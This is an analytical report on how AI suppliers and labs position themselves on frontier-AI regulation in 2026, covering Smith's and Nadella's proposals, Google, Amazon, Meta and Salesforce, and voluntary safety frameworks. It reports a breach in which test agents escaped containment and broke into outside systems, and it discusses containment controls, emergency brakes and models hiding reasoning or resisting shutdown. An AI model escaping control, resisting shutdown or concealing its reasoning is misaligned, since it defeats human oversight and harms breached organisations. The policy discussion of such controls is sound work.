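Smith's complaint in July was more about planning than safety. He told Fortune at a summit in Geneva that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation" (Nusca, 2026, *The problem with US AI policy*) and that "what we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). He added that businesses can't plan without rules. Nolan's report appeared on 9 July, days before the Hugging Face breach.

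He had in mind the export controls that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and the pressure on OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department had cited a cybersecurity risk in Anthropic's case, and the government vetted the partners who got early access to GPT-5.6. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, according to *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026).

Stan reports that Smith thought Washington was right to act on the concern about Fable but objected to the tool it used. His objection is understandable, because a lab that wants to avoid an export order has no published list of capabilities that would trigger one and no test it can run in advance. Its customers are even worse off, because they may have built products on a model that suddenly becomes unavailable. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, so it has a direct commercial interest in avoiding such surprises.

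Washington could also end the surprises by no longer intervening, so a supplier that wants no new laws could make the same complaint about planning as Smith. Smith differs from such a supplier because he thinks the government was right to act. If officials will sometimes pull a model, and sometimes should, Congress might as well specify when. Huang's claim that existing law is enough is weakest on this point, because existing law allowed the government to act in June but didn't make clear when it would act again.

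By October, Smith had better evidence for a safety argument. He told the BBC about "AI agents that have escaped human control" and models powerful enough to put the world's cybersecurity at risk, and said "the moment has arrived."

### Why Smith looks to Britain

With Trump opposed to new rules, Smith wants Britain to lead. According to ITPro, he told the BBC that the UK was best placed to advance "AI safety standards and even rules". His main reason is the AI Security Institute, which he thinks gives Britain the strongest technical ability of any government to test models.

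The other reason is diplomatic. Smith said officials in Washington "don't look at London the way they look at Brussels", and he expects them to accept British standards more readily than European ones. He told ITV that Britain is also respected in the United States and, he believes, in China and Europe. SMARTmania reports that Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the position to promote common principles for AI. According to Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*, Smith thinks American inaction has given Britain a unique opening.

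Britain is a sensible place to look for expertise, but an odd choice for enforcement when the European Union already has a binding law. Republic World's *Microsoft President Says Milk Faces More Regulation Than AI* notes that the British institute's early access to models is voluntary, so it depends on the labs' consent. The institute could do nothing when Anthropic withheld its newest model at Trump's urging. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to apply such a rule to an experiment on a server in California.

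Britain may nevertheless be moving in Smith's direction. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient. Hindustan Times reports that ministers are preparing legislation to increase oversight. Smith's best hope is probably that British evaluators develop tests good enough for other governments to adopt. That would help establish the agreed test that his comparison with milk lacks.

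### What Nadella asks for

Nadella has raised a different concern. On 14 June, well before the breach, he published an essay on X warning of an economy in which companies hand over their value to "a few models that eat everything they see", according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. He feared that these models would absorb the expertise of whole industries and leave most companies without what had made them valuable.

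Nadella's reply to Amodei on 13 September reflected the same fear. He backed deliberate pacing and welcomed embedded evaluators and other efforts to make safety more than "just talk", according to The Free Press Journal. He did not ask for a halt, NDTV notes. He refused to leave control to a handful of entities and demanded broad representation of countries, companies and academic fields.

That condition conflicts with the second step of Amodei's plan, in which frontier companies agree among themselves on standards and on limits to their speed. Nadella objects to this kind of agreement between four or five labs, even if it makes their models safer. He has a point, since those labs would be deciding how fast everyone else gets better tools. But a body with seats for many countries and universities would take far longer to agree, and Nadella did not explain who would choose its members. Microsoft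 also gains when its customers can pick from many models. In the same post, Nadella described the company's strategy as "broad access and choice" at every layer of AI.

Nadella published his longest statement on safety, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", on 10 October. In corporate security, an insider risk is a trusted person who could do damage by mistake or after an attacker has compromised them. To reduce this risk, a bank limits what each employee can access, logs what they do and requires a second signature on large transfers. Nadella wants companies to treat AI models the same way, whether closed or open-weight. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote.

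NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) sets out Nadella's seven principles. The central one is that controls should sit outside the model, so that it cannot grant itself new permissions or override its safeguards. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter. A second model or an independent mechanism should check high-impact decisions, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also wants continuous testing, independent audits and prompt disclosure of failures. Reliable records would help with the duty that Smith proposes, because a company could use them to find out which of its agents had broken into which systems.

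Nadella is wary of using AI to supervise AI. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks* explains his phrase "nested black boxes" as an opaque model inside opaque software, with another opaque model watching both. He wants models to show their reasoning, but warns that this reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision.

This is good engineering advice, but the July breach shows how hard it is to follow. OpenAI was also relying on controls outside the model, and the agents got past them. Nadella partly concedes this when he writes that more advanced models will need more advanced containment. He also sets aside what he calls "the hard problem of alignment", so his approach depends entirely on containment working.

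Nadella appears to favor industry standards over a law. He asks companies to "establish industry standards where existing ones are insufficient" and refers to containment technologies "that we need to standardize on". The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that his October post proposes no regulation and leaves open who would write or enforce the standards. In September he welcomed embedded evaluators but did not take up Amodei's request that governments require them.

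Press summaries tend to merge the two executives' positions. ITPro writes that Nadella "echoed" Smith, and Leong (2026), in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*, puts Smith's milk comparison and Nadella's brake in one headline. The two recommend many of the same things, but Smith wants the law to require companies to tell victims, while Nadella writes only that they should. Smith would also let governments shut a system down, whereas Nadella would give the brake to an "authorized person," who could be a manager. The two positions are compatible, since a law could later adopt the standards Nadella has in mind, but citing him as a supporter of legislation goes beyond what he wrote.

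Smith's rules would apply to labs and cloud providers, whereas Nadella is mostly addressing businesses that use models. He tells them that a model provider's assurances do not relieve them of responsibility. Those businesses would need software to enforce permissions and keep logs. Smith told Bloomberg in September that Microsoft makes "the layer of software that controls AI agents", so the company stands to sell much of what Nadella recommends.

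### From licences to evaluators

Microsoft once asked for much more. On 25 May 2023 Smith gave a speech in Washington that he later released as a podcast episode, Smith, in *Governing AI*, with a five-point blueprint for AI law. Mobile World Live's *Microsoft president calls for AI human safety breaks* lists the points:

1. Companies adopt and build on safety frameworks that governments have led.
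2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electrical grids, water systems and city traffic, have safety brakes.
3. A broader legal framework follows the technical structure of AI.
4. Academics and the public get more transparency and access.
5. Government and industry form new partnerships.

The blueprint's third point proposed the licences. A new regulator would license cutting-edge AI development, with testing standards and compulsory disclosure (CNN, 2023). The data centres that run the most capable models would also need licences. AI that controlled critical infrastructure could operate only in a licensed data centre, whose operator could slow or stop the system if the system's own operator failed to. "We would benefit from a new agency," Smith said (Treasury & Risk, *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency to regulate AI*, 2023). OpenAI had made a similar proposal the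 week before.

IBM opposed a single AI regulator at the time. According to CNN, it argued that each existing federal agency should handle AI in its own field because it understands the sector it oversees. That division of labour is reasonable for an AI system that reads X-rays or scores loan applications. It works less well for a frontier model, which belongs to no sector until somebody uses it. A breach during a lab's internal test may not fall within any agency's sector.

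Smith still proposes the brake he called for in 2023, and he still wants the cloud provider to hold a second one. He has extended the proposal from infrastructure to autonomous machines and now wants governments to have their own switch. He has also added a duty to notify the victims of rogue agents, which is new because there were no such victims in 2023. He no longer proposes a new American agency and now looks to Britain's institute for expertise.

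The October proposals also omit the word "licence", but part of the idea remains. If government evaluators must approve a powerful model before release and can refuse, the developer needs a licence, even if the law doesn't call it one. Smith argued in 2023 that developers should need a licence, but in 2026 he raised it as a question to settle, even though the evidence for licensing had become much stronger. Trump's hostility to regulation is a likely explanation for the softer wording, though Smith has not given a reason.

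### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Some people suspect that executives who ask for rules want to preserve their companies' lead, Republic World reports. Rules could have that effect even if the executives are sincere. Compliance has fixed costs, and Microsoft can easily afford a team of lawyers and testers that would consume a start-up's budget. Requiring approval before release can also protect the first company approved, because its model can win customers while competitors wait.

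Smith has partly accepted this. Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* recounts an earlier interview in which he warned of "onerous administration that would drive up costs" and acknowledged that Microsoft could cope with it more easily than smaller companies. The burden on smaller companies is a reason to keep the rules simple, but it doesn't answer the charge that the rules would help Microsoft.

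A better answer is that Smith would have evaluators look at the most powerful models, which already cost more to train than almost any start-up can raise. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model would not need approval for the model. Smith has not proposed a threshold, however, and this answer holds only if legislators set a high one and keep adjusting it, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability tends to fall.

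The objection also applies to the brake, in a less familiar form. If the law requires a second brake at the cloud provider, developers will need providers that can supply one, and the largest providers already have the staff and software to do it. Developers of open-weight models would have more trouble complying, because they cannot stop copies that run on other people's machines. Nadella has written that he wants open and closed models to thrive side by side. A strict brake requirement would make that hard, and Smith has not explained how an open-weight developer could comply.

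The objection is weakest against the duty to notify victims, because this would cost a start-up almost nothing unless one of its agents broke into somebody's system.

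## Where Google, Amazon, Meta and other suppliers stand

Microsoft took a firmer position on regulation after Smith's October interviews. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said around the start of December that "there is no path forward without regulation", as VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance has described AI companies as begging for rules, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. That description fits Google fairly well, but not Meta or Salesforce, whose chief executives think that labs can set their own pace. Amazon has worded its statements so carefully that either side could cite them as support.

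### Google

Google's most detailed proposal came in July from Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind and is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He wants the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* and the Italian news agency Adnkronos give the main features, which fit together like this:

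1. The AI industry pays for most of the body, technical experts staff it, and it reports to the US government.
2. The body sets formal requirements that a frontier model must meet before it goes on the market.
3. A developer shares each new model with the body 30 days before launch.
4. If the body finds a major risk, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, a private regulator that oversees American brokerages under federal supervision (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). US law requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. Hassabis's body would have the same power over labs only if Congress made membership compulsory for them too. Adnkronos reports that the rules would cover any sufficiently powerful model, American or foreign, but also that he hopes foreign developers will sign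 up. A Chinese lab could refuse to join without losing access to the American market, unless the law barred non-members' models.

The last step is similarly unclear, because Semafor describes it both as a potential "mandated" pause and as a slowdown that labs coordinate. A lab that disagrees would have to obey a pause ordered by an authority but could refuse to join a coordinated slowdown, and the other labs would then have to decide whether to slow down without it. Coordination under a federally supervised body would at least be easier to defend in an antitrust case than a private deal among competitors.

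Industry funding would let the body pay salaries that a government agency can't, but the labs would be paying their own examiner. FINRA has had this conflict for years, but a federal regulator oversees it. Hassabis's proposed body would also need a federal regulator above it, with enough expertise to notice when the examiner had become too lenient. Like Smith's sign-off, a 30-day review before launch would have missed the July breach.

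Google's position is closer to the other labs' than to most suppliers'. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) compared the plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published by mid-July and found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. They disagreed about the federal government's role. According to Adnkronos, Amodei had backed a federal agency in June, whereas Hassabis proposed putting a privately funded organisation between the government and the labs.

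When Amodei called for pacing in September, Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct" and referred back to his own standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He therefore supports a slower pace in principle but has not endorsed every limit Amodei might want.

His latest statement is vaguer. On 30 November he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen quote him as looking forward to "working with governments to get this balance right". Few people in this debate would reject that principle. Even Huang could accept it, since he believes that people can control AI because they build it. The July plan is therefore a better guide to what Google would accept as law.

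Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has talked more about what Google does voluntarily. In *Sundar Pichai*, an October interview with Kantrowitz, he said the company "took a bit longer" over its new Gemini 4 Argon model than over earlier ones because of what the model could do, and that it tested Argon safely and deployed it carefully. He was also emphatic that Google would stay at the frontier, and said its cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" so that its researchers could have the computing power.

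This does not contradict Hassabis's position, because pacing as Amodei describes it allows training to continue. A legal limit on the pace of development would hurt Google, though it might hurt Anthropic or OpenAI more. Google could rent out the computing power that its researchers were not allowed to use, at what Kantrowitz calls a high markup. A lab without a cloud business does not have that option. This may make it a little easier for Google to support limits, though nothing suggests that it is why Hassabis does.

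### Amazon

Amazon supplies Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that have called most vocally for limits. Harvard Gazette's *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (2026) describes Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, as a primary platform for both. Yet Amazon stayed out of the debate until late on 16 September, a day after Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had distanced themselves from the call for a slowdown.

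When asked, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the company did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that labs should release models "when they're ready and safe to use", after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards. Amazon did not call for a slowdown. It also did not say whether it would join the companies that had agreed to work together on safety, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*.

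All of this is consistent with Huang's views, and he had said much of it at Dreamforce the day before. But the spokesperson also warned of risks if companies did not act "collectively", and expected the industry to work through "the right protections" in "partnership with government". This is closer to Amodei's position, because Huang wants each company to decide for itself.

Amazon's phrase "partnership with government" may not mean a law. Asianet Newsable's *AI Security Debate* reports that Amazon wants companies and regulators to introduce "mandatory protections", and groups it with OpenAI and Anthropic, but "mandatory" is the outlet's word and does not appear in Amazon's quoted remarks. The voluntary accord that Trump and six chief executives signed two weeks later was also a partnership with government. Amazon's statement is best read as a comment on good practice that leaves open, probably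 on purpose, whether the law should require it.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has since argued that cybersecurity is a more urgent problem than the stranger scenarios in which AI destroys humanity. He made the argument on 23 October on *The a16z Show*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Huxiu's Chinese-language *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) summarises his reasoning that models can now find many software flaws that people had missed. Because attackers can exploit these flaws, he argues, a business must be able to repair its code with AI agents and deploy the fix within minutes, or it will not withstand future attacks.

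He is right that people can worry about this without believing anything about extinction, and the July breach was itself a break-in. His remedy is for potential victims to patch their systems faster. That would make them harder to attack, whoever the attacker is, and no legislature would first have to agree on what a safe model is. But other companies would then be paying to protect themselves from a lab's experiments, and faster patching wouldn't fix the cause of the breach, which was a test environment that failed to contain the experiment.

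In September, Jassy told students at Harvard Business School that he expects six to eight models to compete in the long run, because customers always want a choice. He thinks the surviving models will all offer the safety customers want, along with the right intelligence, cost and access control. His forecast bears indirectly on regulation. If he is right about the number, an agreement among labs to slow down becomes harder to reach, because more companies might break it. A law would also have to cover more companies, but it would not need their consent.

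Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which is also its customer, but it may not side with Anthropic on regulation because it has other interests to protect. It has also invested in OpenAI, which has committed to several gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, Huxiu reports. Amazon also distributes many other developers' models through its Bedrock marketplace and trains its own. A rule that suits one of these businesses could easily hurt another.

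Amazon might not lose money immediately if one lab slowed down. Jassy said that Amazon's computing capacity for 2026 had sold out, and that customers had booked nearly all of 2027 and reserved much of 2028. If Anthropic needed fewer chips next spring, another customer would probably take them. A long slowdown across all labs is a greater risk to Amazon, because it planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026 alone and needs years of demand to earn that back.

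### Meta

Zuckerberg gave the fullest argument against a coordinated slowdown of any supplier apart from Nvidia. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him close to Huang, because both trust market forces to make models safe. He set out his reasons in a post on X on 15 September, which Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*:

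- People will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so "trust and alignment" will increasingly decide which models succeed.
- A lab whose model causes harm faces significant liability.
- Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and did not wait for its competitors to do the same.
- Labs can bring in independent evaluators without an industry agreement, as Meta already does in several areas.
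- Labs can spend most of their computing power on serving people. Meta has promised to do this, and he regards it as much safer than "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

Zuckerberg does not mention legislation in the post. He discusses pace and voluntary practice, and leaves the rest to the courts. He rejects an industry-wide slowdown, and did so again in an NBC News interview that ClawBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg rejects calls for industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) dates to 24 September.

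Zuckerberg wrote that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," a line also quoted in Business Today. This is partly true. If an agent books the wrong flight or deletes a customer's files, the customer will switch to another one, and the lab that built it will lose money until the agent improves. Under this pressure, safety research helps a lab sell its product instead of slowing the lab down.

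Zuckerberg means alignment with the user, but an agent can do exactly what its user wants and still be dangerous to everyone else. Customers will avoid an agent that disobeys them, but a fraudster will pay for one that helps with fraud. Labs therefore have a market incentive to prevent only some of the harm that worries people. Zuckerberg would have to rely on liability for the rest, and that depends on whether a victim can win in court.

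In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) accuses Zuckerberg of having spent the 2010s amplifying political extremism and addicting teenagers to Meta's apps, with little thought for the consequences. The charge is polemical, and as a judgment of character alone it would prove little about AI, but it bears on Zuckerberg's argument that people will not keep using AI products that harm them. If Yank-Jacobs is even half right, people kept using Meta's apps despite being harmed by them.

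The delay to Muse is better evidence for his side, because it shows that a large company will sometimes hold back a product voluntarily. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Meta gave up by waiting. In a question to Pichai, Kantrowitz described Muse as built with "good models rather than the best". If that is fair, Meta risked less than a lab with the leading model would have.

His promise about computing power is more unusual, because Meta is the only supplier in this debate whose chief executive has offered to limit the share of its resources that goes into recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow. However, limiting the share is a weak constraint when the total is growing. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and reserves 80 for its users, leaving 20 for everything else. If its total grows to 400 units and the proportion stays the same, it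 has 80 left and could do four times as much research on self-improvement without breaking the promise. Zuckerberg also gave no figure, only "the significant majority", so outsiders would struggle to check whether Meta was keeping the promise.

Zuckerberg objects to coordination because he fears concentrated power. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He also says he does not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

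Nadella has a similar fear but supports deliberate pacing, as long as a few companies do not control it. Zuckerberg's version is a reasonable argument against letting four labs decide how fast everyone progresses, but a weaker one against a law, because an elected legislature would set the limit and could change it. Someone who fears concentrated power might even want such a law, to keep a single lab from getting far ahead of the others.

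Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, also speaks for Meta on safety. He joined in 2025, when the company bought 49% of his data business, Scale AI. In September he largely agreed with Zuckerberg but was more specific about outside control. He wanted external evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria that a model must meet before launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. If the overseers could block a launch, their role would go well beyond giving advice. But he proposed this as something labs should do, so Meta could still dismiss them.

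By November Wang sounded much more worried. He wrote that models would become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves" and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* quotes the post, which appeared within hours of OpenAI's chief scientist proposing common limits on all labs.

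Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) points out that Wang did not propose any specific change for the industry. Some readers asked why he was warning about a race he was competing in. On 23 November he replied by defending Meta's record, citing the Muse delay and the commitment on computing power, as Zuckerberg had in September.

Those measures restrain only Meta, but Wang warns of what happens if any company puts most of its computing power into self-improvement without constraint. If he believes this, he needs some way to constrain Meta's competitors too. That could be a law or an agreement between labs, though Zuckerberg has rejected an agreement. Meta's two leaders do not yet openly disagree, but the remedy they share is hard to reconcile with Wang's account of the danger.

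### Salesforce and IBM

Salesforce is mainly a distributor, selling business software that increasingly runs on other companies' models. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had both Amodei and Huang on stage at Dreamforce, and Salesforce is a business partner of both men's companies. TechRadar reports that it had recently launched a product called Claudeforce with Anthropic. Salesforce also built its customer-service model on one of Nvidia's.

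A local television station asked Benioff that day whether he agreed with Huang that no new laws were needed. ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) quotes his answer. He called it "a very fluid moment", describing a situation in which people were still finding out what the models could do. He also mentioned people's differing political orientations and said, "I think that we already have regulations around the models," but did not name any. His answer puts him nearer to Huang than to Amodei, though it leaves him room to change his position.

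Benioff later said that labs can set their own pace but must be held accountable, which is compatible with almost every position in this debate. Huang wants courts to hold labs accountable after they cause harm, while Smith wants an evaluator to do so beforehand. Benioff did not say who should hold labs accountable or when, so it is unclear which of the two he agrees with.

In 2023, IBM said existing federal agencies should regulate AI, each in its own field. This approach regulates how a model is used and leaves its development largely alone. It would suit a company like Salesforce, whose banking and health care customers already answer to regulators.

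Salesforce also has a practical interest in how broadly a law would apply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him making the familiar complaint about fixed costs and arguing that the rules would fail for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now build for themselves. Salesforce's customer-service model is a good example, and fully auditing every such model would be absurd.

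Amodei's plan is for frontier companies, so a high threshold would leave out Salesforce's model. Safety advocates still worry about small models that people can download and strip of most of their guardrails. That worry supports some rules for what a business does with an altered model, but it doesn't mean a customer-service tool needs the same examination as the next Claude.

### The positions compared

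Nvidia's support for a law on renting chips showed that a supplier's position on one kind of AI law is a poor predictor of its position on another. The views of AMD, TSMC and other chip companies on export controls therefore don't show whether they want binding rules for frontier developers.

Each company's view in the table comes from the most senior executive who has addressed the question, or from its spokesperson. All dates are in 2026.

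| Company | Role in the supply chain | New law | Pause or slowdown | Outside evaluators | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs chips, rents computing power, distributes other labs' models, trains Gemini | Wants a US standards body under government oversight | Supports pacing in principle; the labs could coordinate a slowdown after a serious finding | Yes, with access 30 days before launch | 30 November (Hassabis) |
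| Microsoft | Rents computing power, distributes other labs' models, trains its own | Wants outside evaluation, notice to victims and an emergency brake | Supports deliberate pacing, without a halt | Yes; Smith looks to government evaluators | About 1 December (Suleyman) |
| Amazon | Designs chips, rents computing power, distributes other labs' models, trains its own | Wants "the right protections" in partnership with government, but has not asked for a specific law | Has not called for one | Wants rigorous testing, without saying who should do it | 16 September on testing; 23 October on cybersecurity (Jassy) |
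| Meta | Distributes AI through its apps, trains models and publishes some as open-weight | Relies on commercial incentives and liability | Each lab should decide alone | Yes, by the lab's own choice | 23 November (Wang) |
| Salesforce | Sells business software built partly on other companies' models | Benioff says regulations already exist | Each lab should set its own pace | Benioff asks for accountability in general terms | 15 September on new laws (Benioff) |
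| Nvidia | Designs chips and complete systems, distributes open-weight models, trains its own | Opposes new laws on model safety, supports one on renting chips | A lab should pause if its product is unsafe, and close if it cannot contain its experiments | Yes, apparently by the lab's own choice | 3 December (Huang) |

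## Voluntary safety frameworks and what binding rules would add

The labs already have written safety rules, which supports the argument that new laws are unnecessary. In a voluntary safety framework, a company names the model capabilities it is worried about and describes the safeguards each one requires. The company writes the framework, judges its own models by it and can change it. A binding rule would take away at least one of those powers.

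### How a lab's framework works

A framework of this kind has five parts: a capability threshold, a way of testing for it, the safeguards it triggers, someone who decides, and a procedure for changing the rules. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, known or new. The third concerns models with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. The fourth concerns models that could automate research, especially on AI itself. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, although Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems.

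The research threshold matters most to the argument over pacing, and Anthropic admits that it has been hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looked likely to bring further acceleration.

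"Twice as fast" means two normal years' progress in one, and progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power behind the best models triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress is twice as fast only when a single year brings about that much. An 18-fold gain would equal only about 1.3 normal years.

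The July revision also settled whether the threshold applies when AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much. Anthropic would not apply the threshold in that case, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. This is sensible if the aim is to catch runaway progress, but it also means that a lab could come to depend heavily on AI for its research before the threshold had any effect.

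Anthropic has no fixed test for whether a model has crossed the research threshold. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations it will use to decide. Instead, its staff prepare a Risk Report every three to six months, which gives test results, the remaining risks and their reasons for thinking that the benefits justify those risks. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

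Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to run ambitious security projects, look for dangerous tendencies in Claude and publish what it finds. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole. A lab would need a strong argument that its model would not make it significantly easier for anyone, including hostile states and the lab's own chief executive, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet that standard itself.

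Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models pose similar dangers anyway.

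Outside reviewers can criticise the decision but cannot block it. The policy requires at least one full outside review whenever a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. These reviewers would be fairly independent, because the trust approves their selection, they cannot hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

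The two officials who approve a model also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

An older example of how this power can work is Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance, which found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated the model. To its credit, Anthropic published these lapses voluntarily. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company could not extend a legal deadline on its own authority.

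OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar design. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of danger for each, High and Critical. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

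The Critical level therefore covers unreleased models like the one behind the July breach. But it applies only if OpenAI judges that a model has reached it, and a model can do real damage below that level.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a simple promise. The company would not train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The rewrite of February 2026 replaced this with commitments that depend on those competitors. In the July text they cover three situations:

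- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then match or exceed their safety, and will delay its own work until it can.
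- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The list does not include the case where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, though it says it "would strongly consider" a pause. It also gives this case as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argues that if one lab stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

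The first two commitments also apply only to models past the research threshold. The policy calls for safeguards on models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but its clauses on delay do not mention such models.

There is a good case for the change. A promise that one lab will stop does little for the public if a less careful lab then takes its place, and a company may quietly break a promise it cannot realistically keep. But each lab can think of itself as the careful one. If all labs reason like Anthropic, none stops, and each can truthfully blame the others. OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the adjustment and judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

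Anthropic's policy at least makes the company's reasoning public. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies this partly by pointing to other labs, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

None of this supports Huang's view that each lab can just decide to wait. Anthropic argues in the policy that the industry-wide standard would work best if third parties decided which labs must make a safety case and which cases were adequate. A law of that kind could also bring Anthropic's own promise back into force. If every frontier lab had to make a convincing safety case and an outside body published its verdicts, Anthropic would have the "strong evidence" about its competitors that its second commitment requires. It would then be committed to delaying until it was at least as safe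 as they were.

### The suppliers' own policies

In February 2025, Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework. Both use the labs' method of naming dangerous capabilities and withholding a model with those capabilities until it has adequate safeguards. Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment describes how the company rates and reduces the risks of its models.

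The three documents cover only models that the companies develop themselves, so Amazon's policy applies to Nova but not to Claude, even though Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's servers. This division of labour is reasonable because a cloud provider knows much less than the lab about how the lab trained its model. But it also means that a supplier's framework does almost nothing to restrain the supplier's customers. Huang's remark to Klein about refusing computing power to some systems went further, but it would be even easier to withdraw than a written policy.

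Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that in September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models, which forbids them to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Unlike a lab's safety framework, which sets out when the company should hold a model back, Microsoft's code covers how the model should behave, so it is closer to a specification for training than to a rule on release.

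The ban on resisting shutdown would support the emergency brake that Smith wants, which would be of little use if the system worked around it. But a written ban doesn't make a model comply. Microsoft would have to train the model to obey and test whether it does, including when obeying would stop the model from finishing its task.

The ban on hidden reasoning is harder to check. A tester could catch a model that writes out a plan and then lies about it, but might never notice one whose real reasons are missing from its written reasoning.

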